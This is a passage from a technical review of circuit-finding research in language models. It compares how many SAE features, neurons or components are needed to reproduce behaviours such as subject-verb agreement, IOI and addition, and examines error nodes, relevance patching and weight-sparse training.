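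### What happens without the error nodes

In the agreement circuits, error nodes count towards the total. Each error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers, so three of them contain 1,536 numbers, slightly more than the 1,500 activations in the neuron circuit.

Applying the empty dictionary from earlier to this experiment shows how misleading the count can be. From layer 2 onwards, Pythia-70M has 12 places with a dictionary, and a sentence such as "The girls that the assistants hate" has six tokens. If every dictionary were empty, the tested part of the model would consist of 72 error nodes. A circuit with all 72 would have a faithfulness of exactly 1, which looks better than the real result and explains nothing. (Counting each error node as 512 neurons would be unfair in the other direction, since most of those numbers are small and perhaps only a few matter.)

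Marks and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 100 nodes are error nodes. They noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect with better SAEs, and suggested that this share could measure SAE quality. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* argues that judging SAEs by node count instead can favor a worse one.

To address the unfairness, Marks and colleagues also plotted curves for circuits without error nodes. They removed each node by replacing it with its average, which eliminates the part of the error that varies from sentence to sentence. Removing the attention and MLP errors made the circuits somewhat worse. When the residual-stream errors were removed too, performance levelled off far below the full model's, however many features the circuit included. The paper plots this ceiling but doesn't give its value. *What is the functional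 role of SAE errors?* reports that ablating the residual-stream errors in Gemma 2 2B "completely destroys the model's performance".

So the features alone could not reach the far end of the tail in this experiment. A circuit with error nodes can reach it, but those nodes have no known meaning.

Using fewer dictionaries is one way to raise the ceiling. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* placed only four SAEs in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and left out error nodes. It also replaced the threshold with a mask trained to select features that work well together. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features, and its relative-clause agreement circuit had 55 nodes.

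Those numbers are much better, but they apply to a narrower question. The original model runs intact between one dictionary and the next, and that computation isn't counted as part of the circuit. The result therefore shows which information has to be present at four points in the model, but not how the model computes it. The trained mask also did better than integrated gradients on every task, slightly on agreement and by a large margin on predicting the output of Python code. Part of a long tail can therefore come from scoring nodes one at a time.

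### Why a small error can matter so much

An unexplained variance of 1–15% may be less tolerable than it sounds. The preprint's appendix also reports how much the model's prediction loss on ordinary text rises when a reconstruction replaces the activation at a single place, and the two measures are often inconsistent.

| Place in Pythia-70M | Variance unexplained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 4 | 17% | 0.01 |
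| MLP output, layer 2 | 1% | 0.11 |
| Residual stream, layer 0 | 8% | 0.24 |
| Residual stream, layer 1 | 15% | 0.45 |
| Residual stream, layer 3 | 4% | 0.58 |

The layer 4 attention SAE leaves more variance unexplained than any other (slightly more than the stated range), but it raises the model's loss by almost nothing. The largest rise, 0.58, comes from the layer 3 residual-stream SAE, which leaves only 4% of the variance unexplained. A rise of that size means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of about 1.8 on a typical token. This is the effect of a single SAE, and the agreement circuits pass through several in a row.

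The "share of loss recovered", another common measure, also understates the damage. The layer 3 dictionary scores 95%, but this is relative to setting the whole vector to zero, which would raise the loss by about 12. The missing 5% is therefore still a serious increase, of about 0.6.

Variance is a poor guide partly because it covers everything the vector encodes across all kinds of text. Whether the subject is singular or plural probably accounts for very little of that. If it accounted for 3%, a dictionary that missed 4% of the variance could lose the distinction completely. SAE training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector regardless of how later layers use it.

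Where the error occurs also matters, because the residual stream can carry a signal past a poor attention or MLP dictionary. In Pythia-70M, replacing an attention output with its reconstruction raises the loss by at most 0.05, and replacing an MLP output raises it by at most 0.15. Replacing the residual stream raises it by at least 0.24. This pattern matches the damage Marks and colleagues saw when they removed the error nodes.

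### The circuit that people can read

For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues labelled every feature in a circuit by hand. To keep the work manageable, they set a high threshold of 0.1, which left 86 nodes (69 features and 17 errors). The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21.

Judging by their labels, the features carry out a plausible procedure. At the subject, 48 features detect whether the noun is singular or plural. Another 5 respond to the start of the relative clause or to similar boundaries, and 16 near the end detect that the clause is over and promote a singular or plural verb. Attention carries the subject's number to the last token, where the model predicts the verb.

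The error nodes appear at every stage, with 8 at the subject, 4 at the word "that" and 5 at the last token. They make up nearly half the nodes in the middle stage. Marks and colleagues could assign them to a stage only by their position in the graph, because nothing in an error node indicates what it represents. In the full diagram they showed at a 2025 conference, 8 of the 17 are in the residual stream, 5 in MLP outputs, 3 in attention outputs and 1 in the embeddings.

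The diagram also shows that the 69 features represent far fewer than 69 distinct ideas. At least eight residual-stream features at the subject's position have the same label, "plural nouns". Some of these are in different layers, because a fact that stays in the residual stream needs a new feature in each layer's dictionary. Others are in the same layer and may differ in ways the label doesn't capture. Other features represent single words, such as "boys", "women", "athletes" and "doctors".

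The 86 nodes recover only 21% here, which is surprising because about 100 recover most of the performance in the main result. The main result averages over four variants, and this one may be harder than the rest because it has more token positions to cover than a bare subject. The 86 also include nodes in the first two layers, 5 of them error nodes, and these don't affect the score because the test starts at a later layer. It is unclear whether these differences fully explain the gap.

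People labelled a different circuit from the one behind the headline number. Nodes below the labelled circuit's threshold account for 79% of the performance, and about a fifth of its own nodes are unreadable. Lowering the threshold would recover more of the behaviour, but people would have to label each added feature, and the added error nodes can't be labelled. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit for the same task already had 223 nodes at a faithfulness of 0.21.

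## The same task in Llama 3.1 8B with a different choice of neuron

The 1,500 units that compared so poorly with features in Pythia-70M were output coordinates. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement task with actual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that is over a hundred times larger. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly, and circuits of SAE features were about as large, so features had no clear advantage this time. The method also scored nodes differently from the earlier one.

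### What went into a circuit

Arora and colleagues used the same four sentence templates, with 300 pairs for training and 40 for testing, and again replaced each node outside the circuit with its average. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs.

They built a separate circuit for each kind of node, whereas Marks and colleagues mixed attention, MLP and residual-stream nodes in one graph. A circuit of MLP neurons therefore has no attention nodes, and attention runs normally during the test. The 200-neuron circuit leaves out the heads that carry the subject's number to the verb, just as the 26-head IOI circuit left out the MLP blocks. The comparison with SAE features of the MLP output is still fair, because those circuits cover the same blocks and also leave out attention.

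The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and have 32,768 features, eight for every coordinate of the vector. The Pythia-70M SAEs had the same number of features for a vector with only 512 coordinates instead of 4,096. An error node could again join a circuit if its score was high enough, and it counted as one node, which favours the SAEs. Neurons leave no error, so a neuron circuit can reach a faithfulness of 1 if it is large enough.

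### Why neurons make shorter circuits than output coordinates

Llama's MLP blocks are gated, which means that they multiply two signals together. From its input $x$, a block computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{down}}\,h,$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The 14,336 entries of $h$ are the neurons. The 4,096 entries of $m$ are the output coordinates.

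The neurons form a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, so the choice of axes matters. For example, a simpler nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero turns the values 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same two values become $\sqrt{2}$ and 0, which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the block computes. This makes training more likely to align useful quantities with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

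The choice of output coordinates, by contrast, is arbitrary. The model adds the outputs to the residual stream, and later layers read the stream through weight matrices. One could therefore rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust the matrices to match without changing what the model computes.

The choice of unit can inflate a circuit because each neuron writes to all 4,096 output coordinates through its column of the down-projection. Suppose a single neuron carried the subject's number, its column looked like random draws from a bell curve, and the behaviour depended on exactly that column's direction. The largest 500 or so output coordinates would then carry half of the neuron's contribution. A circuit built from output coordinates would need hundreds of nodes in place of one, and the many smaller coordinates would form a long tail that has nothing to do with how the model handles grammar.

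Using integrated gradients to score nodes, Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Neuron scores were more spread out, with more very large values, so it took fewer neurons to reach the same total. High-scoring neurons were also distributed fairly evenly across the layers, while high-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

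### Relevance patching

Even so, neuron circuits scored with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with relevance patching (RelP). For a sentence $x$, its counterpart $x'$ and a node with activation $v$, the score is

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial\, m(M_{\text{repl}},\,x)}{\partial\, v(x)},$$

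averaged over the sentence pairs. Here $m$ is the logit difference and $M_{\text{repl}}$ is a replacement model. It gives the same outputs as the original, but its gradients follow simpler rules.

| Operation | Calculation | Rule for the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i$ divided by the vector's overall size | Hold the divisor constant |
| SiLU | $x_i \cdot \sigma(x_i)$ | Hold $\sigma(x_i)$ constant |
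| Attention | Weighted sum over earlier tokens | Hold the weights constant |
| Product of two signals | $g \cdot u$ | Halve the gradient |

Ordinary gradients can miss an effect completely. SiLU has a minimum near $x = -1.28$, where its output is about −0.28 and its slope is zero, so multiplying the slope by the input gives an attribution of zero. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at 0.22 and multiplies it by −1.28 to get −0.28, which is exactly the change in output from an input of zero. Normalisation causes a similar problem. Doubling the whole residual stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so the ordinary attributions of everything in the stream sum to zero. Holding the divisor constant prevents this.

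The half rule prevents attribution from counting products twice. If $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, their product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients assigns 3 to each, which adds up to 6. Without the rule, attribution would double at every gated block on a path, so after ten blocks it would be 1,024 times too large.

These rules conserve attribution exactly when the baseline is zero, but only approximately when the baseline is a second sentence. For example, if $g$ falls from 3 to 1 while $u$ stays at 2, the product drops by 4, but the halved gradient predicts a drop of 2.

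Integrated gradients use the model's real gradients but took ten backward passes in this experiment, while RelP took one. The price of RelP's speed is that it ignores some real effects. A neuron gets no credit for changing where a head attends or how strongly the model normalises. (The final tests used the original model, so a badly chosen circuit would still have scored badly.)

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the same time in *RelP* and checked its estimates against actual interventions on the IOI task. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the estimates correlated at 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for a single ordinary gradient. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the MIB benchmark, with whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and it had the same average score as an ordinary gradient method,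 0.08.

### Two hundred neurons

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and complement scores on the agreement task. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position, so a six-token sentence has over 2.7 million candidates. RelP helped the SAEs less: it slightly improved circuits of MLP-output features and did not improve circuits of residual-stream features.

The choice of unit probably matters more than the scoring method. Jafari and colleagues also applied RelP to Pythia-70M, with output coordinates as the neurons, and got about the same counts as Marks and colleagues, so better scoring doesn't remove the gap by itself. But neither group tested actual neurons in Pythia-70M. Its MLP blocks are not gated, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have helped newer models pack in more features while staying sparse. The 2024 result may therefore be partly right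 about older models.

The pairs of sentences also make the task easier than most, because the researcher knows in advance which contrast to look for and anything the two sentences share cancels out of the scores. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without the counterpart sentences, scoring the nodes against a baseline of zero. Neurons again gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The ranking also held when they ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages.

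The pattern was similar in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The comparison with SAEs is less decisive in Gemma, since the neurons approached the SAEs' performance. Increasing the SAE width from about 16,000 to 65,000 features in the 2B model made little difference, so the narrow SAEs used in Llama may not have been a serious disadvantage.

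### The tail inside the neuron circuit

Two hundred nodes is a small fraction of the millions of candidates, but it is still a lot for choosing between two verb forms. The circuit has to carry little more than one bit of information, because the templates fix almost everything else in the sentence and the averages that replace ablated neurons preserve whatever the sentences have in common.

The contributions also fall off slowly. For the template with a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), Arora and colleagues traced a 500-node circuit with integrated gradients and listed its 100 highest-scoring nodes. The largest score is 0.516, the tenth is 0.197 and the hundredth is about 0.033. The top ten add up to about 2.7, while the other 90 on the list add up to about 6 in absolute value. The tail is long partly because a neuron counts once for every position where it matters,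 so one neuron that responds to plural subjects appears three times.

Many of the 100 neurons are also hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues used existing automatic descriptions, which give each neuron one label for positive activations and another for negative ones. The neuron for plural subjects has one label about the token "podem", a Portuguese verb form, and another about "direct references to objects or concepts". Its role became clear only when they examined the texts that activate it most. They report such an analysis for five neurons. The tail has no error nodes, but interpreting it still takes a lot of work.

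The circuit needs many more edges than neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, with up to about 500,000 edges between them, and ranked the edges by how much of the final logits passes through each. The best version of RelP blocked gradients through the MLP blocks in between, so that each edge represented only the direct effect of one neuron on another. It needed about 100,000 edges to reach just over 80% faithfulness, or about 100 for every starting neuron.

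The 100,000 edges are hard to compare with the 200 neurons, which can have at most 19,900 edges among themselves. The procedure also removes a neuron only when it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, and the test, as described, ablates the removed neurons without cutting individual edges. The edge count therefore depends on the particular ranking used. Far fewer edges might be enough under a different ranking, but the diagram as it stands is much too large to read.

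### From Dallas to Austin

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also includes an example of multi-step reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to find Texas first and then Austin. Anthropic researchers had traced these steps in their own models with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 questions of this type and no counterpart prompts.

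They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens. They also removed 12 neurons by hand, because these were active in every dataset and at many positions. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They then picked out 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
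| "Capital" | 6 |
| "State" | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The groups match those in the earlier transcoder graphs, and most have the effects their names suggest. Scaling a group's activations by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Intervening on a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

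This is good evidence that some neurons represent intermediate steps, but much weaker evidence that the circuit is short. The 23 neurons are only 9% of those traced, and the researchers chose them for their descriptions, so the other 234 have no stated role. The count also excludes contributions below 0.5%. Changing an answer is easier than producing it, since one strong neuron can redirect a computation that hundreds of others carry out. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has "too many neurons" for a person to interpret easily.

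In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group the neurons automatically. They describe each neuron by the input tokens that drive it and the output tokens it promotes, cluster neurons with similar profiles, and have a language model name the clusters. They asked for 64 clusters on the capitals questions. Silencing the "Dallas Texas" cluster lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, and silencing a cluster for the first token of capital cities made "Texas" the top answer. Silencing most of the other clusters individually had little effect.

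Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had similar success with the naming step in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had a language model group the nodes directly, and it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step capitals questions. Clustering makes a long tail easier to inspect, but the computation still runs through the same neurons, and the researcher chooses the number of clusters.

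### Harder tasks

Only the agreement result here has a full curve of faithfulness against the number of neurons. On harder tasks, Arora and colleagues looked for individual neurons with a clear role, so their results don't show how large the whole circuit is.

One such task was addition, with 10,000 problems using numbers from 0 to 99. For every possible last digit of the sum, at least one neuron's attribution separated sums ending in that digit from the rest well, and for some digits almost perfectly. One neuron supplies 3.67% of the output logits on average when the sum ends in 2 and almost nothing otherwise. Most of the others supply about 1–2% at best. A circuit for a single sum can leave out the neurons for the nine other digits, but a circuit for addition in general needs the neurons for all ten. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier and may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

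They also asked the model for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly indicated the language of the prompt, and tens indicated the word or the property it describes, such as temperature. No single neuron represented "opposite" across all the prompts, although one neuron was active on every prompt in the capitals task.

Both tasks suggest that circuits grow with the variety of inputs they must cover, even in a good basis. Inputs built from the agreement templates have little variety, so we shouldn't expect 200 neurons to be enough for ordinary text.

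### Models trained to have short circuits

Training a different model can also shorten a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix, which left about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, so the model is less likely to spread one concept over many units.

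They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss low, usually at 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right token. They replaced each removed node's value with its average over all the training data. This is a harder test than using the average over one template, because it also removes the information that all the task's sentences share.

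Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons detect the opening quote and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

The tail is shorter but remains. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by adding edges. The quote circuit is also one of the simplest. A circuit that counts nested brackets can be explained clearly using six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. That explanation leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. In the more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

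In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined the surviving weights one at a time. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. The rule held up for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. That still leaves 85% of the sampled weights in the sparse model without a reliable short description.

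Sparse activations can have a similar effect. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons was enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. On 15 further prompts, 14 circuits reached that level within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Each circuit covers only one prompt, and the search had few active neurons to choose from.

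### The model's share of the tail

The three kinds of comparison suggest different causes for a long tail. Replacing output coordinates with neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller in the same model and on the same task, so the choice of units caused nearly all of that excess. Replacing neurons with SAE features made little further difference. Training a sparse model instead of a dense one made circuits about 16 times smaller when each model was described in its own units, which means that much of the length must also depend on training. Adversarial training had a similar effect on edge counts in GPT-2 small. The factors of 100 and 16 can't be compared directly, because one is based on node counts and the other on edge counts.

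The last few hundred nodes remain with both neurons and features, which may be partly due to the model itself, but a better basis could still exist. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP block to imitate one of their sparse blocks and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. The dense block was imitating a computation with a short description, but that description wasn't apparent from its neurons. Sparse training may likewise shorten circuits partly by aligning a similar computation with the neurons, in which case the 16-fold difference would also be partly due to the choice of basis.

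The scoring method also lengthens the tail somewhat. Gao and colleagues found that trained masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution, at every loss level they tried. The 200 neurons in Llama came from a ranking, so 200 is an upper limit on the number the agreement task requires.

To separate the model's share from the basis's share, we would need a sparse model that carries out the same computation as a given dense one. Gao and colleagues made a start by training a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They changed a channel for quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, which became much more likely to write a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task. But these tests altered one channel at a time, so they don't show how much of the dense model's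 behaviour a whole translated circuit would recover.

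## Components, neurons and features compared on six tasks in Gemma 2 2B

The agreement experiments compared features with neurons or output coordinates on a single task, and none built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits from these components, from neurons and from features on six tasks in Gemma 2 2B. Their feature circuits were about a tenth the size of their neuron circuits, and removing them did roughly as much damage. However, their rule for choosing nodes made the feature circuits smaller from the start, so the size difference is weaker evidence for a shorter tail than it appears.

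### The tasks and the units

Two of the tasks are adding two-digit numbers and evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)". The third is IOI. The other three are multiple-choice. One asks for an object's colour, which the prompt has just stated, and two use school science questions from the easy and challenge sets of the ARC benchmark. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples per task to find circuits. Each example had a counterpart with different numbers, a flipped truth value, swapped names or reordered answer options. They used integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect on the log-probability of the correct answer.

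Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with 8 attention heads and one MLP block of 9,216 neurons. The features came from Gemma Scope SAEs, one for the residual stream after each layer, with 16,384 features each. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for every example by keeping the top K% of nodes. They tried values of K from 1 to 30 and used 10 for their main results.

| Unit | Number in the model | Candidates in one example | Circuit for one example at K = 10% |
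|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 234 | 234 | 24 |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 239,616 | about 24,000 |
| Features | 425,984 | 10,700–31,100 | 1,070–3,110 |

The third column is important later in this report. As in Pythia-70M, most features are inactive on both an example and its counterpart, so they score zero. Li and Subramani therefore took the top K% of the features with a nonzero score. Ten percent of all features would be 42,598, which is more than the number with a nonzero score. They also summed each node's score over token positions, so a neuron counts once per example, whereas Arora and colleagues counted it once per token.

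### Reuse, necessity and specificity

To get one circuit for a whole task, Li and Subramani kept the nodes that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. Call this consensus circuit $S$ and the circuit for example $i$ $C_i$. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the consensus:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

If every example used the same nodes, reuse would be 100%.

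Necessity measures how much the model loses when the consensus circuit is missing. Li and Subramani set the circuit's nodes to zero and measured accuracy on new examples, then did the same with a random set $R$ of equal size from outside the circuit:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without } R - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}.$$

For example, if the model scores 80% when intact, 70% without the random nodes and 10% without the circuit, necessity is 0.75.

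A circuit can be necessary for a task only because the model needs the circuit's nodes for everything. The specificity gap tests for this by taking the drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit and subtracting the average drop on the same task from removing each of the other five circuits. In the Gemma comparison, Li and Subramani express both drops as percentages of the task's original accuracy.

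| | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average consensus circuit | about 23 nodes | 2,242 nodes | 226 nodes |

The component circuits are consistent because each 24-node circuit includes nearly all of the model's 26 MLP blocks, whatever the task. The blocks almost always score higher than the attention heads. On addition, the average circuit contains 23.7 MLP blocks and 0.3 attention heads. The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic are identical. As this overlap would suggest, removing one task's circuit harms another task as much as its own.

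Neurons and features both separate the tasks much better, and about equally well. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55–72% of it on the three multiple-choice tasks, while removing another task's circuit cost 26–31%. On these four tasks, necessity was 0.57–0.75 for features and 0.61–1.03 for neurons. (A value above 1 means that removing the random set slightly improved accuracy.)

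On the other two tasks, Boolean logic and IOI, necessity and the specificity gap were near zero for every kind of unit. Boolean logic is a poor test because the model scores 51% on a choice between two answers, so it has almost no ability to lose. The IOI result needs another explanation, because the model answers that task perfectly. Without these two tasks, the average specificity gap would be about 42% for features and 45% for neurons.

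Features seem to be reused more than neurons, but most of the difference comes from addition, where reuse is 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Over the other five tasks, the averages are about 13% and 10%. These percentages may be too high. The average consensus circuit has 2,242 neurons, which is 9.4% of the roughly 24,000 in each example's circuit. Reuse could equal 9.4% only if every consensus neuron appeared in every example's circuit, but a neuron needs to appear in only half of them to count as consensus. The true value for neurons must therefore be between 4.7% and 9.4%. If the feature percentages are too high for the same reason, the comparison would change little, but both kinds of circuit would be even less consistent than they look.

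Scoring the nodes with RelP instead of integrated gradients gave similar results, although reuse was lower, especially for components. The two methods often ranked components' importance differently, with rank correlations of only 0.13–0.42 in the Gemma models. The broad differences between kinds of unit therefore seem more reliable than the list of units in any particular circuit.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

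Li and Subramani conclude that feature circuits are about as necessary and specific as neuron circuits "with about a tenth of the units". But for each example they kept 10% of 239,616 neurons and 10% of at most 31,100 features, so the neuron circuits were already 7.7 to 22 times larger before they looked for overlap between examples. If neurons and features were reused across examples at the same rate, the consensus circuits would differ in size by the same factor. The measured ratio is about 10 at K = 10% and 8 to 19 at the other values of K, so the selection rule alone could explain the difference in size.

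The rule doesn't guarantee that removing the smaller circuit will do as much damage, so the similar necessity is a real finding. But to interpret it, we need to know how much damage would come from removing an equally small neuron circuit. Li and Subramani chart size and necessity separately and don't match the two kinds of circuit by size. The closest pair in their data is neurons at K = 1%, with about 300 nodes on average, and features at K = 10%, with 226. If removing those 300 neurons does nearly as much damage as removing the full 2,242, the apparent compression disappears, but if it does much less, features have a real advantage.

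Reported necessity is similar for neurons and features at every K. At K = 1%, ablating fewer than 40 features did about as much damage as ablating 300 neurons. This comparison has the same flaw, because nobody tested the best 40 neurons.

Some signs suggest that the neuron circuits are larger than they need to be. Averaged over the five models in the main study, the specificity gap for neurons falls from 29.4 points at K = 10% to 18.1 at K = 30%, so the extra neurons make the circuits less specific to their tasks. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for agreement in Llama, even counting a neuron again at each position. Their task was easier and their model different, but that is still far fewer than the 24,000 neurons per example here.

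The units also come from different places in the model. The neurons are all in MLP blocks, while the features describe the whole residual stream, including attention's contributions. Setting one residual-stream feature to zero can remove the contributions of many blocks and heads, but removing them at the source would take many neurons and would still miss the heads. A feature circuit could therefore be smaller because of where the intervention is made, even if the dictionary provides no advantage.

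The placement of the SAEs can also make feature circuits longer, because they count the same information again in each layer's SAE, while neuron circuits count the neuron that wrote it once. It is unclear which effect is larger. Comparing neurons with features of the MLP outputs would have been fairer, and in Llama such features had no clear advantage over neurons.

### The part that stays in the error

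The 226 nodes include no error nodes. Li and Subramani calculated each SAE's error on the original input and kept it fixed while they removed features. On the task prompts, the fraction of variance the SAEs leave unexplained runs from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22.

Keeping each SAE's error fixed at its value on the original input can partly undo an ablation. Suppose a feature at layer 10 is set to zero. The SAE at layer 11 then encodes the altered residual stream, but the model adds back the original error, which contains whatever that SAE missed about the original activation. The same happens at every later layer, so if the errors contain information about the answer, that information keeps re-entering the model. This would make feature circuits look less necessary than they are, and may be one reason their necessity stops at 0.75 while that of neurons reaches 1.03.

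Because the errors were held fixed, the experiment also can't show how much of each task the features could perform alone. Nobody removed the error nodes, so there is no ceiling to compare with the one that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. Li and Subramani also didn't test the circuit with everything else removed. Their necessity test resembles the complement test, in which removing one essential part can do as much damage as removing the whole circuit. Removing the 226 features does a lot of damage, but it remains unknown how many features are needed to produce 50% or 90% of the behaviour.

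### A tail across examples

The IOI result suggests a different kind of tail. The consensus circuit has 256 features, and removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 1.00. Li and Subramani then removed each example's own top 10% of features, which lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats (a fall of 12 nats divides the probability by about 160,000). They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

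The second half of this evidence is weaker than the first. Ablating an example's own circuit removes more than 1,000 features, at least four times as many as the consensus circuit contains, which Li and Subramani chose using that same example. They don't report the effect of removing a random set of that size. The two results also use different measures. A name can become much less likely and still be more likely than the other name, so a large fall in log-probability doesn't prove that the model would get the answer wrong.

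Still, the explanation is plausible, because the names change from sentence to sentence. Suppose a sentence needs ten features, four for the template and three for each of the two names. If the dataset uses 100 names and each has its own three features, the full task needs 304 features, even though each sentence needs only ten. A rule that keeps only nodes found in at least half of the examples would return the four template features and miss the ones that distinguish one name from another.

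We can put a lower limit on this tail. A node outside the consensus circuit appears in fewer than half of the examples, so it takes more than two such nodes to fill one place in every example's circuit. If each example has $n$ nodes and reuse is $r$, the circuits for all the examples together contain more than

$$|S| + 2(1-r)\,n$$

different nodes. For IOI, with 256 shared features, reuse of 22% and at least 1,070 features per example, the total is over 1,900. For neurons, the average values give more than 45,000, or about 19% of all the neurons in the model. The real totals could be far higher, although many of these nodes probably contribute little to any answer.

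Li and Subramani tested SAEs with 65,536 features per layer on the three tasks with the most reuse. Reuse stayed about the same on IOI and the colour questions and fell slightly on addition. Larger SAEs tend to split a general feature into several specific ones, which could lengthen the tail, but splitting doesn't seem to be the tail's main cause on these tasks, at least between the two widths they tried.

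How researchers combine scores across examples also affects which nodes enter the circuit. Marks and colleagues averaged each node's score over the dataset, so a feature with a very large effect in a few examples could enter the circuit. The consensus rule ignores effect size once a node is in the top 10%, and excludes any node that appears in fewer than half of the examples. On IOI, this rule seems to have kept common nodes instead of the important ones.

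### When one task has several circuits

Different words probably cause only part of this tail, because a model may also use different procedures for examples that researchers treat as one task. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), using circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small and two larger models. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one version was faithful on another. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

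In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in the remaining 7 neither did. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplied 101 of the pairs. In this task, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In all nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence, each circuit worked on the other version, so a change of surface form doesn't always lead to a different circuit.

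These results don't conflict with the 91–100% reuse of components in Gemma, because Rai and colleagues counted edges, and two circuits can contain nearly the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. Among the pairs that failed in both directions, the median overlap was 0.45 (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either).

A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still merge two procedures that a reader could mistake for one. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a dataset that combined addition and entity binding. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits scored on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60). But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. About 70% of the combined circuit's edges appeared in only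 one of the two separate circuits.

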